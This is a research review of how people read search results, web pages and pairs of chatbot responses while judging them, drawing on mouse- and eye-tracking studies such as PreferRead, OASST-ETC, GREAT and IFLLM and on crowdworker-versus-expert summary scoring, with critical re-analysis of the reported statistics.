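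Participants' attention did not depend on trust. Of the 33 who answered written questions, 15 trusted the ordinary results more and 12 trusted the overviews more. Eight mentioned the need to check the information in an overview.

Search Engine Journal published another study of AI Overviews, in which people could scroll within the overview. It reports a median scroll depth of 30% and an average of 75%, and concludes that most people stop reading after the top third. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same people. With a median of 30%, at least half the values are 30% or lower and the rest can't exceed 100%, so the average can't be higher than 65%. The 30% figure may be correct, but it is weak evidence.

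### People who judge search results

Search engine companies also pay people to judge whether documents answer a query. These relevance assessors resemble the evaluators of chatbot responses more closely than web readers do, because they must judge every document, even the boring ones.

Li and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement*, tracked people's eyes as they assessed documents and asked them to mark the relevant text. The paper divides the process into two stages. The assessor first reads to form a preliminary judgment of the document's relevance, then reads on with that judgment in mind.

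The researchers also tried to predict which parts of a document people would look at. Features unrelated to the query, such as a word's position and length, were better predictors than query-related features, such as whether the word matched a search term. This is consistent with attention declining down the page, but people could also be responding to other features of the text.

If assessors do form an opinion in the first stage, they have a reason to stop there. Stopping early should cause more mistakes when the verdict is "not relevant". One good passage is often enough to make a document relevant, so an assessor who finds one can safely skip the rest. To be sure that a document is irrelevant, an assessor would have to check all of it, but they have little reason to continue if it looks irrelevant. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment had to mark the relevant text, so they also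 had a reason to keep reading after they had decided, unlike assessors who only pick a grade.

Poor results can also make people look longer. In Allawati and colleagues' study, participants rated each results page for relevance after using it, and they tended to spend longer on the links when they gave lower ratings, probably because they were still searching for an answer. An assessor grading a single bad document doesn't have that reason to keep reading.

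People can fixate on a search result without reading it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *From Skimming to Reading*, built an experimental search engine that recorded people's eye movements and asked them which results they had examined. People did not remember reading 45.8% of the results they had fixated on. They may have forgotten some, but the researchers concluded that people skim results first and then read only some of them. Some of the 25 people who looked at the tenth link in Melbourne may therefore have only glanced at it.

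### Leaving a page and giving a verdict

Web readers and assessors both seem to look quickly at a text, then decide whether to read more. Features other than the topic influence where they look, and a glance at a passage is poor evidence that they read it. The satisficing account, in which readers leave a passage when it stops being useful, would predict similar behavior.

The numbers from web browsing are less likely to apply to assessors. Many short page visits are steps on the way to another page, whereas an assessor opens a document to judge it. Uninterested web readers also leave, so the people who reach the bottom of an article are mostly interested in it. Uninterested assessors have to stay until they submit a verdict, but they can submit one without reading to the end, and those paid per document earn more per hour by deciding early.

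In Allawati and colleagues' pilot sessions, people took longer when a researcher stayed in the room, so the researcher left during the main study. Assessors who work at home unobserved may stop sooner than participants in a laboratory.

### How layout moves the stopping point

When a text has headings, people may look at those and skip the paragraphs between them, which the Nielsen Norman Group calls the "layer-cake pattern." They may reach the last heading and still miss most of the text, so headings can move the stopping point down the page without getting people to read much more of the text. In plain text without headings or bold type, people are more likely to follow the F-shaped pattern and concentrate on the beginning.

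Bullets and numbers help people spot the separate items in a list, but when several items begin with the same words, people skip those words and start reading further along the line. Bold type also draws the eye to particular words, which helps only if the writer chose the right ones.

People who would have read on can stop at the bottom of the screen. Designers have used the term "illusion of completeness" since 1998 for a screen that looks finished although the page continues below. A paragraph cut off by the edge of the screen shows that there is more to read, while a neat gap there may suggest that the text is over. The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) advises writers of health websites to put the most important content above the fold. According to ODPHP's *Display Content Clearly on the Page*, people use what they can see to decide whether to scroll, and readers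 with low literacy may have trouble scrolling.

The same features vary between chatbot responses. An evaluator comparing two responses may skim the one with headings to the end but read only the opening of the one in plain paragraphs. If both appear in small scrolling boxes, a gap at the bottom of one box could make that response look complete when its last paragraph is still out of sight.

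## Mouse-tracked reading during preference annotation

De Langis and colleagues recorded how people read when they compare two responses. Annotators worked through 1,000 response pairs in which the text was blurred until they moved the cursor over it. They often chose a response without finishing both, and they skipped more words in the one they rejected.

The pairs in the resulting dataset, PreferRead, come from the helpfulness part of Helpful-Harmless, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022. The prompts often include earlier turns of the conversation. Chosen responses average only 142 words and rejected ones 130 because the researchers left out the longest tenth of items. They also left out pairs in which both responses had fewer than three words.

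The researchers hired 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant judged ten pairs of responses, and each pair received three judgments. The researchers told participants to read as normally as possible, to read the dialogue and both responses carefully, and to re-read whatever they wanted. The prompt appeared above the two responses, and the software randomized which one went on the left.

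A word counted as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The researchers dropped trials in which an annotator had covered less than 10% of the words.

### What a coverage of 55% means

On average, annotators covered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% in the prompts. The difference is small but statistically significant. De Langis and colleagues do not give separate coverage figures for chosen and rejected responses.

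Ordinary word skipping accounts for part of the missing 45%. Esteve, Perea and colleagues report that people skip about one word in three the first time through a text. Strukelj and Niehorster cite skipping rates of about 76% for words of one or two letters and 5% for words of nine or ten.

The 160-millisecond rule also misses words that people read while moving the cursor steadily, as participants in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* sometimes did. Suppose someone does this at Brysbaert's average speed of 238 words a minute, or 252 milliseconds per word. The English news texts in *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* average 4.6 letters per word, so with a space after each word, the cursor would spend about 45 milliseconds on each character. It would spend about 180 milliseconds on a four-letter word and 135 on a three-letter word, so the rule would not count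 any word of three letters or fewer as read.

Eight of the 20 words in the vaccine example are that short ("the", "in", "a", "two", "and", "it", "any" and "has"), so a person who moved the cursor steadily over the whole response would have a coverage of 60%, even though every word had been in focus.

PreferRead's annotators were slower, at roughly 315 to 340 milliseconds per word of the responses. A steady sweep at that pace would miss only one- and two-letter words and cover 85% of the vaccine example. But the average probably includes pauses and re-reading, so they may have gone faster the first time through. The 55% is therefore best compared with a figure below 100%, but it is hard to say which figure.

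The result also depends on the threshold researchers choose. DiLi Lab, which hosts the original mouse-reveal software, describes 160 and 4,000 milliseconds as default limits that users can change, and one of its examples uses 200 and 3,000. A minimum of 200 milliseconds would also exclude the four-letter words for the person reading at 238 words a minute, reducing coverage of the vaccine example from 60% to 50%.

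### The skipped words

De Langis and colleagues also found that annotators skipped an average of 15.6 words in the response they chose and 21.7 in the one they rejected. Annotators rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response, apart from the opening label "Assistant:", but skipped them more and more often towards the end, especially in rejected responses. The researchers conclude that people often make up their minds partway through.

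These numbers are too small to include every word that failed the 160-millisecond test. The average response in PreferRead has 136 words, so at 55% coverage an annotator leaves about 61 words uncovered. The skipped words make up less than a third of those. The numbers can't be percentages either, because skipping 15.6% or 21.7% of the words would mean a coverage of around 80%.

De Langis and colleagues do not define a skipped word. They may mean one that the cursor never touched. If so, the cursor passed over roughly 89% of the words in chosen responses and 83% in rejected ones, and the other uncovered words are those it crossed too quickly to count. They might instead mean only the words after each annotator's last stop, but this is less likely because they also report some skipping at the beginning.

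If the cursor never touched these words, annotators missed the equivalent of a sentence or two in each response, much less than a reader might infer from the coverage figure.

The averages also don't show where individual annotators stopped. If a rejected response has 130 words, an average of about 22 skipped words could mean that everyone missed the last 22, or that two annotators in three read everything and the third stopped halfway. The cursor logs contain each person's stopping point, but the researchers report only how often people skipped words at each relative position, averaged over many trials.

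Coverage could also decline over the course of a response even if every annotator read to the end. When Strukelj and Niehorster's participants read normally, they returned more often to the earlier words of texts about as long as PreferRead's responses. In a mouse-reveal study, a word visited twice has two chances to pass the threshold, so this rereading could raise the coverage of early words.

### Going back to a response

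De Langis and colleagues divided each trial into three sections: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. They counted a section as re-read if the annotator left it and later came back, ignoring visits of less than a second. Annotators re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They went back to the chosen response in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. Annotators therefore revisited the prompt slightly more often than the rejected response, although de Langis and colleagues write in the abstract of the version published in May 2026 that annotators rarely revisited the prompt.

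Of the annotators who re-read anything, 74% returned to the chosen response last. The researchers interpret this as a final check before submitting. If the button for choosing a response was near that response, some of these visits may just have been the cursor moving to the button, although the one-second minimum excludes quick passes.

Most people re-read in some of the ten trials but not all. They did not re-read more often when the two responses were similar in meaning, although one might expect them to if they were looking for small differences.

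The re-reading rates are hard to reconcile with the average of 2.47 moves annotators made between sections. Reading the prompt and both responses once takes two moves, and each return adds at least one. The three re-reading rates add up to about 0.9 returns per trial, so the average should be at least 2.9 if everyone read all three sections.

The researchers may have counted moves differently, for example by counting a repeated move only once. Otherwise, annotators must often have spent less than a second on one of the three sections. That would be a bigger problem than missing the last few lines of a response. The researchers have released their data, so others could check this.

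### Stopping and rejecting

De Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators recognise a weaker response early and see no reason to finish it. But skipping could also lead to the rejection. A person may stop reading because a response is dull or because they are in a hurry, miss its best points, and reject it for lacking them. Either way, rejected responses would have more skipped words.

If people got tired, neglected whichever response they read last, and rejected it as a result, they would tend to prefer the one they read first. Annotators showed no significant preference for the first or second response, which is some evidence against this effect. However, the researchers do not report coverage by position, so it is unclear whether people neglected the second response at all. People can also lose patience with a response because of its style or layout, wherever it appears.

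Re-reading could also produce some of the difference by itself. An annotator might skip the same number of words in both responses, choose one, and then look at it again and read some of the words they had skipped. The chosen response would then have fewer skipped words, even though the annotator read both equally carefully before deciding.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Let S be the average number of words an annotator skips on the first reading of either response, and R the number that a return visit picks up. If return visits are equally thorough for both responses, then

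$$S - 0.384R = 15.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S - 0.254R = 21.7$$

This gives about 34 for S and 47 for R. On an average return visit, an annotator would have to read more previously skipped words than the average annotator had skipped, which is implausible unless those who went back had skipped far more than the others.

Annotators might read more thoroughly when they return to the chosen response. In the extreme case, they pick up nothing when they return to the rejected response, and S is 21.7. They would then have to pick up about 16 of those 22 words on each return to the chosen response for re-reading to explain the whole difference. That is possible, but re-reading seems more likely to explain only part of it.

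Researchers could avoid this problem by counting only the words an annotator reads before leaving a response for the first time. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* uses a similar first-pass measure for reading times, and PreferRead's logs should make it possible to calculate one for coverage.

That still wouldn't show whether stopping leads annotators to reject a response. To test this, researchers could, for example, block the submit button in a random half of trials until the annotator had uncovered the last line of both responses. If annotators chose differently in those trials, their decisions in the others must have depended partly on where they stopped.

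Stopping early is often less risky in the response that looks worse. Once someone has read 100 words of a bad answer, the last 30 would have to be very good to change the verdict. But one serious error at the end of the better-looking answer could reverse it, so the 15.6 words that annotators skipped in chosen responses may matter more than the 21.7 they skipped in rejected ones.

### Coverage and agreement

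De Langis and colleagues also tested whether reading behaviour was related to agreement. For each item, they compared pairs of annotators who had chosen the same response with pairs who had chosen different ones. The p-values in the table are before correction for multiple tests. The last row shows how much the words that the two annotators spent time on overlapped, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical sets).

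| Measure | Pairs who agreed | Pairs who disagreed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 58% | 57% | 0.683 |
| Reading time per word of the responses | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.021 |

Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed, while looping (going back and forth between the two responses) was more common among those who disagreed. A loop includes re-reading, but the two patterns may differ because people go back once to confirm a choice and several times when they can't make one.

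Agreement was modest overall. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed rate of disagreement D_o with the rate D_e expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. PreferRead's alpha is 0.25. If annotators chose each of the two positions about half the time, the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) is 0.5 and the observed disagreement (D_o) is 0.375, so two annotators disagreed on just over a third of items.

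Because coverage was almost the same in both groups, de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality. But annotators can agree and still be wrong. For example, all three may choose a response that ends with dangerous advice because they stopped reading before they reached it. The researchers also warn that annotators who skip the end may overlook relevant information.

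PreferRead also has no independent record of which response was better. The items in the original dataset have labels, but each label came from a single annotator who may have skipped the ending too.

Differences in difficulty could hide any harm from skimming. People can stop early and still agree when one response is obviously better, but they may read more and still disagree when the choice is close. If skimming causes disagreement on other items, these effects could cancel out, leaving average coverage about equal whether people agreed or disagreed. Difficulty may also explain why people who disagreed read more slowly and made more loops.

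The comparison also understates how much coverage differs between annotators in the majority and those who disagreed with them. When three annotators disagree about two responses, the split is always two against one. The two in the majority form an agreeing pair, and each forms a disagreeing pair with the third, so their coverage counts towards both averages. If the third annotator had covered 10 percentage points less than the other two, the disagreeing pairs would average only 5 points less. Doubling the observed difference to correct for this gives only about 2 points, so annotators who disagreed with the majority probably didn't cover much less of the text than the others.

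Reading closely doesn't guarantee a good choice either. In one of de Langis and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other brings up mayonnaise and claims its most interesting feature is its use as a weapon. The annotator spent a long time on that claim, then chose the response containing it.

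### How the method affects the estimate

The mouse-reveal method probably lowers coverage. People can read a word just beside the cursor without putting the cursor on it. PreferRead's annotators also read slowly, at about 185 words a minute. Ten items take about 19 minutes at that pace, and the fixed $3 fee also covered the tutorial, so annotators had a reason to stop early. But the method did not bother most people. Of 68 participants who answered a survey after the pilot study, 8 commented positively on the mouse tracking and 7 negatively.

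Other parts of the design probably raise coverage. The instructions asked people to read carefully, and participants had to use the mouse to reveal the text, so some may have guessed that the software was recording what they read. They also judged only ten pairs, so they had less time to get bored than someone who does this work all day.

The researchers removed the trials with less than 10% coverage, which made up 1.9% of the total, or about 57 of 3,000. They think some participants may have moved on by accident and been unable to go back, but others may have chosen a response without reading much of either. Keeping these trials would have lowered the average coverage of the responses from 55% to about 54%.

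People can understand text that they read with the mouse. In *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing*, participants answered multiple-choice questions about news articles with accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing, even when the researchers hid the top or bottom half of every word. De Langis and colleagues suggest that future annotation tasks include such questions about the later part of each response, though they did not ask any in their own study.

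The exclusion of long items is harder to correct for. If annotators skip the same share of every response, then at PreferRead's rate for rejected responses, about 17%, they would miss about 100 words of a 600-word response. If they instead stop reading after about 108 words (the average length of a rejected response minus the average number of skipped words), they would miss about 492. Comparing short and long responses within PreferRead could give some indication of which is closer to the truth, but only for responses of up to 338 words.

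## Eye tracking of people judging model responses

An eye tracker can record people as they read a response, without making them uncover it with a cursor. In two laboratory studies, evaluators looked at short responses for about as long as it takes to read them in full. In a third study, which used webcams and longer responses, people looked mostly at the beginning, and some barely read at all.

### Short responses in the laboratory

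Lopez-Cardona and colleagues built their dataset, OASST-ETC, from 360 prompts in OpenAssistant Conversations and chose the two most contrasting responses to each. All 24 participants had at least a master's degree. Each judged the responses to 30 prompts and could decline up to 15 others for lack of background knowledge. Participants read the prompt, saw and rated one response at a time, then chose the better one. They had a reason to stop reading the second response if they found it much worse than the first, but they had nothing to compare the first with while reading it.

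The tracker recorded no fixation on about half of the words, but participants probably had time to read everything. Words received 0.78 fixations on average, including those that received none, and first fixations lasted an average of 0.34 seconds. If later fixations were about as long, participants looked at an average response of 58 words for about 15 seconds, which is about how long it would take to read at Brysbaert's average speed.

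*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dataset called GREAT, with eye movements recorded from 38 students. The texts averaged 65 words and came from MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot responses that other people had already compared. The researchers left out mathematics and code and kept each text to a single screen so that no one had to scroll. Each student read 15 pairs, one text at a time, pressing a key to start and finish each text. Both texts then appeared together, and the student had 30 seconds to mark a preference on a five-point scale.

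Students spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each text, or about 182 words a minute. That is slower than Brysbaert's average, as expected for people reading in a second language, and long enough to read everything. But the times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.4 seconds. A student who spent one standard deviation less than the average, 12 seconds, would have had to read 325 words a minute to finish a 65-word text. Some students may have skimmed, although some of the short times may have been for shorter texts.

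Both studies recorded eye position 60 times a second, but they counted very different numbers of eye movements. He and colleagues found about 109 eye jumps per text, or 1.7 per word, more than twice the 0.78 fixations per word in OASST-ETC. Reading in a second language may explain some of the gap, but the rest probably comes from how each team's software separates fixations from jumps. For example, if the software merges fixations on two neighbouring words into one, one of the words appears unread. The 51% omission rate in OASST-ETC may therefore depend on the software as well as the readers.

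### Time spent on better and worse responses

Participants in OASST-ETC spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The effect size was 0.20, so the average difference was a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed, participants spent more time per word on the rejected response in about 58% of pairs. Rejected responses also had longer first fixations and more fixations per word.

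The labels "chosen" and "rejected" came from the volunteers who had ranked the responses for the original dataset. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept these labels, partly because developers would use them to train models. If a participant disagreed with the volunteers, the response the participant preferred still counted as rejected. The results therefore show how participants read responses that the volunteers had ranked lower, which may not be the ones the participants disliked.

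The difference in time per word could also come from length, because the rejected responses were shorter. If a person looks at every response for two extra seconds while deciding how to rate it, that adds 50 milliseconds per word to a 40-word response but only 29 to a 70-word one, even when the person reads both at the same speed.

Rejected responses may also contain more words or sentences that are slow to read. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the responses through a program that predicts reading times from the text alone. It also predicted more time per word for the rejected responses, with an effect size of 0.12. Word length can't be the reason, because the chosen responses had longer words, which usually take more time to read.

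In GREAT, He and colleagues tested whether three gaze measures were related to the texts' MT-Bench scores. The table's last column gives their estimate of the chance that a text had the top score, first at the measure's lowest value and then at its highest.

| Measure | Prediction for better texts | Result for better texts | Chance of top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze time per pixel | Less | More | 7% to 74% |
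| Backward eye jumps | More | More | 28% to 79% |
| Total fixation time | Less | Less | 68% to 30% |

The researchers had expected people to read better texts faster and so spend less time per pixel. They found the opposite, but describe the result as support for their hypothesis.

Another odd result is that better texts received more time per pixel but less total fixation time. Both could be true if the better texts were shorter. A student who spends 18 seconds on a 50-word text and 24 seconds on an 80-word text spends less time on the shorter one but more time per word. But better texts also scored higher on a measure of how unexpected their words are, summed over the whole text. That sum usually grows with length, which suggests that the better texts were, if anything, longer. The researchers' models don't include text length, so we can't tell from them whether length explains the result.

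The links are weaker than the percentages in the table make them look, because few readings were near the extremes. Together, the three gaze measures account for only about 10% of the variation in the scores. The scores came from MT-Bench's judges rather than the students, who agreed with them about 80% of the time. When He and colleagues predicted the students' own strong preferences, adding gaze data to a text-based model raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9% at best. Strong preferences made up only about 30% of the data. With weak preferences and ties included, the best improvement was from 50.5% to 51.7%.

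### Longer responses and webcams

For longer responses, the best gaze evidence comes from ordinary webcams. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) presents IFLLM, a dataset of gaze and cursor records from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The records cover 1,336 tasks. Workers compared two responses side by side in 695 of them and scored one response at a time in the other 641.

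Workers picked topics they wanted to know more about from a list of Wikipedia titles, then asked chatbots at least three questions about each. If a response was too long for its box, they had to scroll inside the box to read on. About ten times a second, the software estimated which character the worker was looking at and recorded which one the cursor was on. To calibrate the webcam, workers clicked eight buttons around the screen while looking at them, and could continue only if the estimated accuracy reached 70%.

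On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, but in the left-hand one they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Chang and colleagues conclude that the layout changes where people look. Measurement error could also contribute. The opening words on the right and the end of the first line on the left are both near the middle of the screen, so if the webcam software tends to place people's gaze too close to the centre, it would produce some of this pattern.

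Workers reached the end of short responses quickly and then looked back at earlier parts. They moved through longer ones more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. But the researchers measured both position and time as proportions, so slower progress doesn't necessarily mean slower reading. Suppose someone reads 240 words a minute and spends one minute on every response. They finish a 120-word response in 30 seconds, but get only halfway through a 480-word response in the full minute. The workers may have read long responses at their usual pace without giving them enough extra time.

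Individual workers behaved very differently from the average. Chang and colleagues sorted the gaze records into groups with similar paths through the response. In some groups, workers read the response and then paused to mark a judgment or type the next question. In others, they read steadily to the end, stopped partway and went back, or barely read at all. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so the groups are better seen as examples of behavior than as distinct types of reader.

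Webcam eye tracking can be off by several lines of text, so someone recorded as stopping halfway may have stopped earlier or later. The cursor records are more precise, and they show the same slower progress through longer responses. But they do not independently confirm the gaze data, because the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to where they were looking. Workers also had to move the cursor into the box to scroll a long response. Chang and colleagues found that cursor and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long responses but only weakly for short ones.

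### Workers with little recorded reading

IFLLM probably overstates how much workers usually read, because the researchers removed some of those who appeared to read least. They calculated two averages for each worker. One appears to be the share of gaze records that fell inside a response box, with a cut-off of 75%. The other is the position of the furthest character the worker looked at, as a share of the response's length, with a cut-off of 30%.

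Of the 83 workers who took part, 39 fell below at least one of these cut-offs. The researchers then checked workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 workers whose summaries were weak or vague. These workers had done only 9.4% of the tasks. The 30% cut-off is lenient, because a single glance or a stray gaze estimate near the end of a response counts as reaching it. A worker who averaged less than 30% had therefore either read very little or used a poor webcam.

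In IFLLM, Chang and colleagues plot both averages for each worker but don't give an overall percentage to compare with the 55% coverage in PreferRead.

Other parts of the study also encouraged reading. Workers chose their own topics, asked their own questions and knew they would have to summarise the conversation. At first, the researchers accepted only workers with "master" status, which is for people with a good record on the site. They later admitted other workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate.

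Workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on the questions and answers in each task. Each task had three questions with two responses each, so a worker had six responses to read. Even if typing the questions and waiting for the answers took no time, 90 seconds would allow 15 seconds per response, enough to read about 60 words at Brysbaert's average speed. The rule would have stopped workers from clicking straight through, but they could meet it without reading much of a long response.

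The averages also depend heavily on a few people, since 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. If frequent workers learn to find the important parts quickly, or get bored, their habits will affect the averages more than those of people who did only one or two tasks.

### Predicting the choice from gaze and cursor

Chang and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which of two responses a worker preferred from how the worker had read them. Models given only the question and the two responses were right about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding gaze and cursor measures raised accuracy to 64%. The best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It reached 63% without the gaze measures and 61% without the cursor measures, so the cursor measures were slightly more useful. For short responses, it relied more on gaze,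 probably because workers could read them without moving the mouse.

The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers apparently chose the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the model. This can make a model look more accurate than it would be with new workers or responses. With all the measures, accuracy was 61%.

The prediction result shows that people read the responses they prefer somewhat differently from the others, but it doesn't show how much of either they read. A model could predict equally well whether workers read 90% of the preferred response and 80% of the other, or 30% and 20%.

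One of the measures was how far workers read in the right-hand response. The further they read, the more likely the model was to predict that they preferred that response. The link flattened among workers who had read very little or nearly everything. Chang and colleagues think people tend to finish a response they like. People may also sometimes prefer a response because they have read more of it, which is the same problem of cause and effect as in PreferRead.

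Some of the useful measures may reflect what workers did after deciding. The model could use the total time a worker looked at each response, including while marking the answer or typing the next question. If workers glanced back at their favourite during these periods, the model could use those glances to predict a choice they had already made. The researchers tried to exclude these periods from other measures, but had to estimate when they began and ended.

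### Slower reading of fewer words

OASST-ETC and PreferRead seem to disagree. Readers in the first study spent more time per word on rejected responses, while annotators in the second skipped more of their words. But a person can read a response more slowly and still read less of it. The total time T that someone spends on a response is

$$T = c \times N \times t$$

where N is the number of words in the response, c the share of them that the person reads, and t the average time per word read. Here is an example with invented numbers:

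| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the response | 70 | 50 |
| Words read | 70 | 40 |
| Time per word read | 250 ms | 300 ms |
| Total time | 17.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Total time divided by all words | 250 ms | 240 ms |

This person reads the rejected response more slowly than the chosen one but leaves its last ten words unread. The rejected response therefore gets more time per word if the average includes only the words read, but less if it includes all the words.

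In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report an average of 0.53 seconds per word, about twice the 0.27 seconds that the number and length of the fixations imply. The difference is probably because the reported average covers only words with at least one fixation, about half of the total. If so, an unread ending would not have lowered the average.

The average number of fixations per word includes words that were never fixated, since it could not otherwise be below one. This average was higher for rejected responses, so participants could have read a smaller share of the words in those responses only if they looked at the remaining words often enough to make up for it. For example, if they fixated 50% of the words in chosen responses an average of 1.5 times each, and 45% of the words in rejected responses 1.8 times each, rejected responses would have more fixations per word (0.81 against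 0.75). The study doesn't report separate omission rates for chosen and rejected responses, so it can't show whether this happened.

A simpler explanation is that people treat short and long responses differently. An average response in OASST-ETC takes about 15 seconds to read, so stopping halfway saves only seven or eight seconds. Participants also had to rate each response separately, which gave them a reason to read even the bad ones. In PreferRead, the responses were more than twice as long, and annotators only had to choose between them. Someone might read slowly to the end of a bad 58-word response but give up on a 130-word one.

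Slow reading may even cause people to stop. A badly written response, even if it contains as much information as a better one, can fall below a satisficing reader's threshold for reading on because each sentence takes longer to understand.

### Precise instruments and short texts

Bolliger and colleagues' EMTeC has the most precise gaze measurements, recorded with a much faster tracker than those used in OASST-ETC or GREAT. But its participants read machine-written texts without comparing them, and the texts gave them little reason to stop. The table compares the instruments and text lengths.

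| Dataset | Instrument | Text length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMTeC | Laboratory tracker, 2,000 samples a second | At most 130 words | Read and answer questions |
| OASST-ETC | Laboratory tracker, 60 samples a second | 58 words on average | Rate two responses and choose one |
| GREAT | Laboratory tracker, 60 samples a second | 65 words on average | Read two texts and mark a preference |
| IFLLM | Webcam and cursor, about 10 records a second | Sometimes long enough to need scrolling | Question chatbots and judge their responses |

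Even the responses in IFLLM may not have been very long. Chang and colleagues trained several small language models to imitate them, and those models' responses had an average length of 229, presumably in words or tokens (words and pieces of words). If the original responses were similarly long, many were much shorter than the 600-word responses for which skimming would save the most time. Stopping halfway through 600 words saves about 76 seconds at Brysbaert's average reading speed.

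Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*. They had a language model write stories of about 500 words and steered its writing with a program that predicts eye movements. They then recorded the eye movements of native and non-native English speakers reading the stories, and asked them for ratings. The researchers chose fiction partly to motivate readers, who may therefore have been more willing to finish than someone comparing two answers about tax or software.

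Scrolling makes long responses harder to study, because the same point on the screen shows different words as the reader moves down. Researchers can account for this by recording the scroll position along with the gaze. Allawati and colleagues tracked people's eyes in a laboratory and measured how long people looked at each link while scrolling through search pages. A similar experiment with two long responses could show where evaluators stop reading, and whether they stop earlier in the response they reject.

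## Crowdworkers and experts judging summaries

Most annotation projects don't record gaze or cursor movements, so researchers often look for signs of careless reading in the judgments themselves. One way is to have crowdworkers and experts score the same texts. Studies of machine-written summaries have found large differences between the two groups' scores. The crowdworkers may have read carelessly, but the groups may also have seen different material, had different training or understood "quality" differently.

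### The same systems scored twice

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) compared crowdworkers with the experts of the 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), where research groups tested their summarization systems on the same material. For each of 44 topics, each system condensed ten news articles into a 100-word summary. One of eight experts then scored each summary from 1 to 10 for linguistic quality and for overall quality, which also covered content.

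Gillick and Liu picked eight systems that covered the range of expert scores and paid Mechanical Turk workers seven cents per summary to score them again. Two workers judged each summary, for a total of 704 judgments. Workers also gave a separate score for content.

| System | Overall quality, experts / workers | Linguistic quality, experts / workers | Content, workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 / 7.03 | 5.64 / 7.27 | 7.27 |
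| B | 4.84 / 6.78 | 5.27 / 6.97 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 / 6.51 | 4.93 / 6.85 | 6.49 |
| D | 4.20 / 6.15 | 4.09 / 6.59 | 6.50 |
| E | 3.91 / 6.19 | 4.70 / 6.54 | 6.58 |
| F | 3.64 / 7.06 | 6.70 / 7.78 | 6.56 |
| G | 3.57 / 5.82 | 3.43 / 6.33 | 6.28 |
| H | 3.20 / 5.75 | 5.23 / 6.06 | 5.62 |

System F is a baseline that copies the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reaches 100 words. Crowdworkers and experts both gave it the highest score for linguistic quality, as expected, since a journalist wrote those sentences to be read in sequence. But crowdworkers also ranked it first for overall quality, while experts ranked it sixth of eight. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability matters more to amateurs than to experts, or is at least easier for them to recognise.

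Most of the disagreement about the ranking concerns F. The workers' average scores put the other seven systems in the same order as the experts' did, except that D and E changed places. After Gillick and Liu corrected for different workers having judged different summaries, D also fell behind G. Workers scored F only 0.03 points above A overall. They placed it fourth for content, so some of them may have noticed that it left things out, though few of the differences in content scores were significant.

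Individual workers were less consistent than these averages. Two workers who scored the same summary for overall quality differed by 2.4 points on average, whereas two people picking numbers from 1 to 10 at random would differ by 3.3. Workers were also inconsistent when they compared summaries directly, as in preference annotation. In an early version of the task, some preferred summary y to x and z to y, but x to z.

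Gillick and Liu also calculated how much of the variation in overall scores they could explain by knowing only who the judge was. The answer was 44% for workers and 28% for experts. But these figures are hard to compare, because the workers were far more numerous and did only about five tasks each. Sorting n completely random scores by k judges still "explains" an average share of

$$R^2_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

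This analysis used one score for each of 352 summaries. With eight experts, chance explains 2% of the variation. Gillick and Liu don't say how many workers took part, but if 100 of them gave these scores, chance would explain 28%. The gap between 44% and 28% is therefore weak evidence that workers differed more than experts in how strict they were, though they probably did, since their individual averages ranged from 1.0 to 9.5 and the experts' only from 3.0 to 6.1.

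### What a 25-second cutoff catches

The clearest sign of shallow reading in this experiment is how fast some workers finished. Gillick and Liu rejected every task completed in less than 25 seconds, nearly 30% of the total. In these tasks, workers typically gave the same score in every category, usually 10.

Each task showed a short description of the topic, two reference summaries by experts and the summary to score. The three summaries come to about 300 words, so the cutoff caught only people who went faster than 720 words a minute. That is three times Brysbaert's average reading speed and faster than Carver's figure for scanning. An average reader would need 76 seconds, and the freelance writers and journalists in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), who reported reading 358 words a minute on average, would need 50.

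A worker who took 30 seconds therefore passed the check, but at average reading speed could have read only 119 words, a little more than one of the three summaries. Gillick and Liu don't report how long the accepted tasks took, so we can't tell how many of the remaining workers skimmed.

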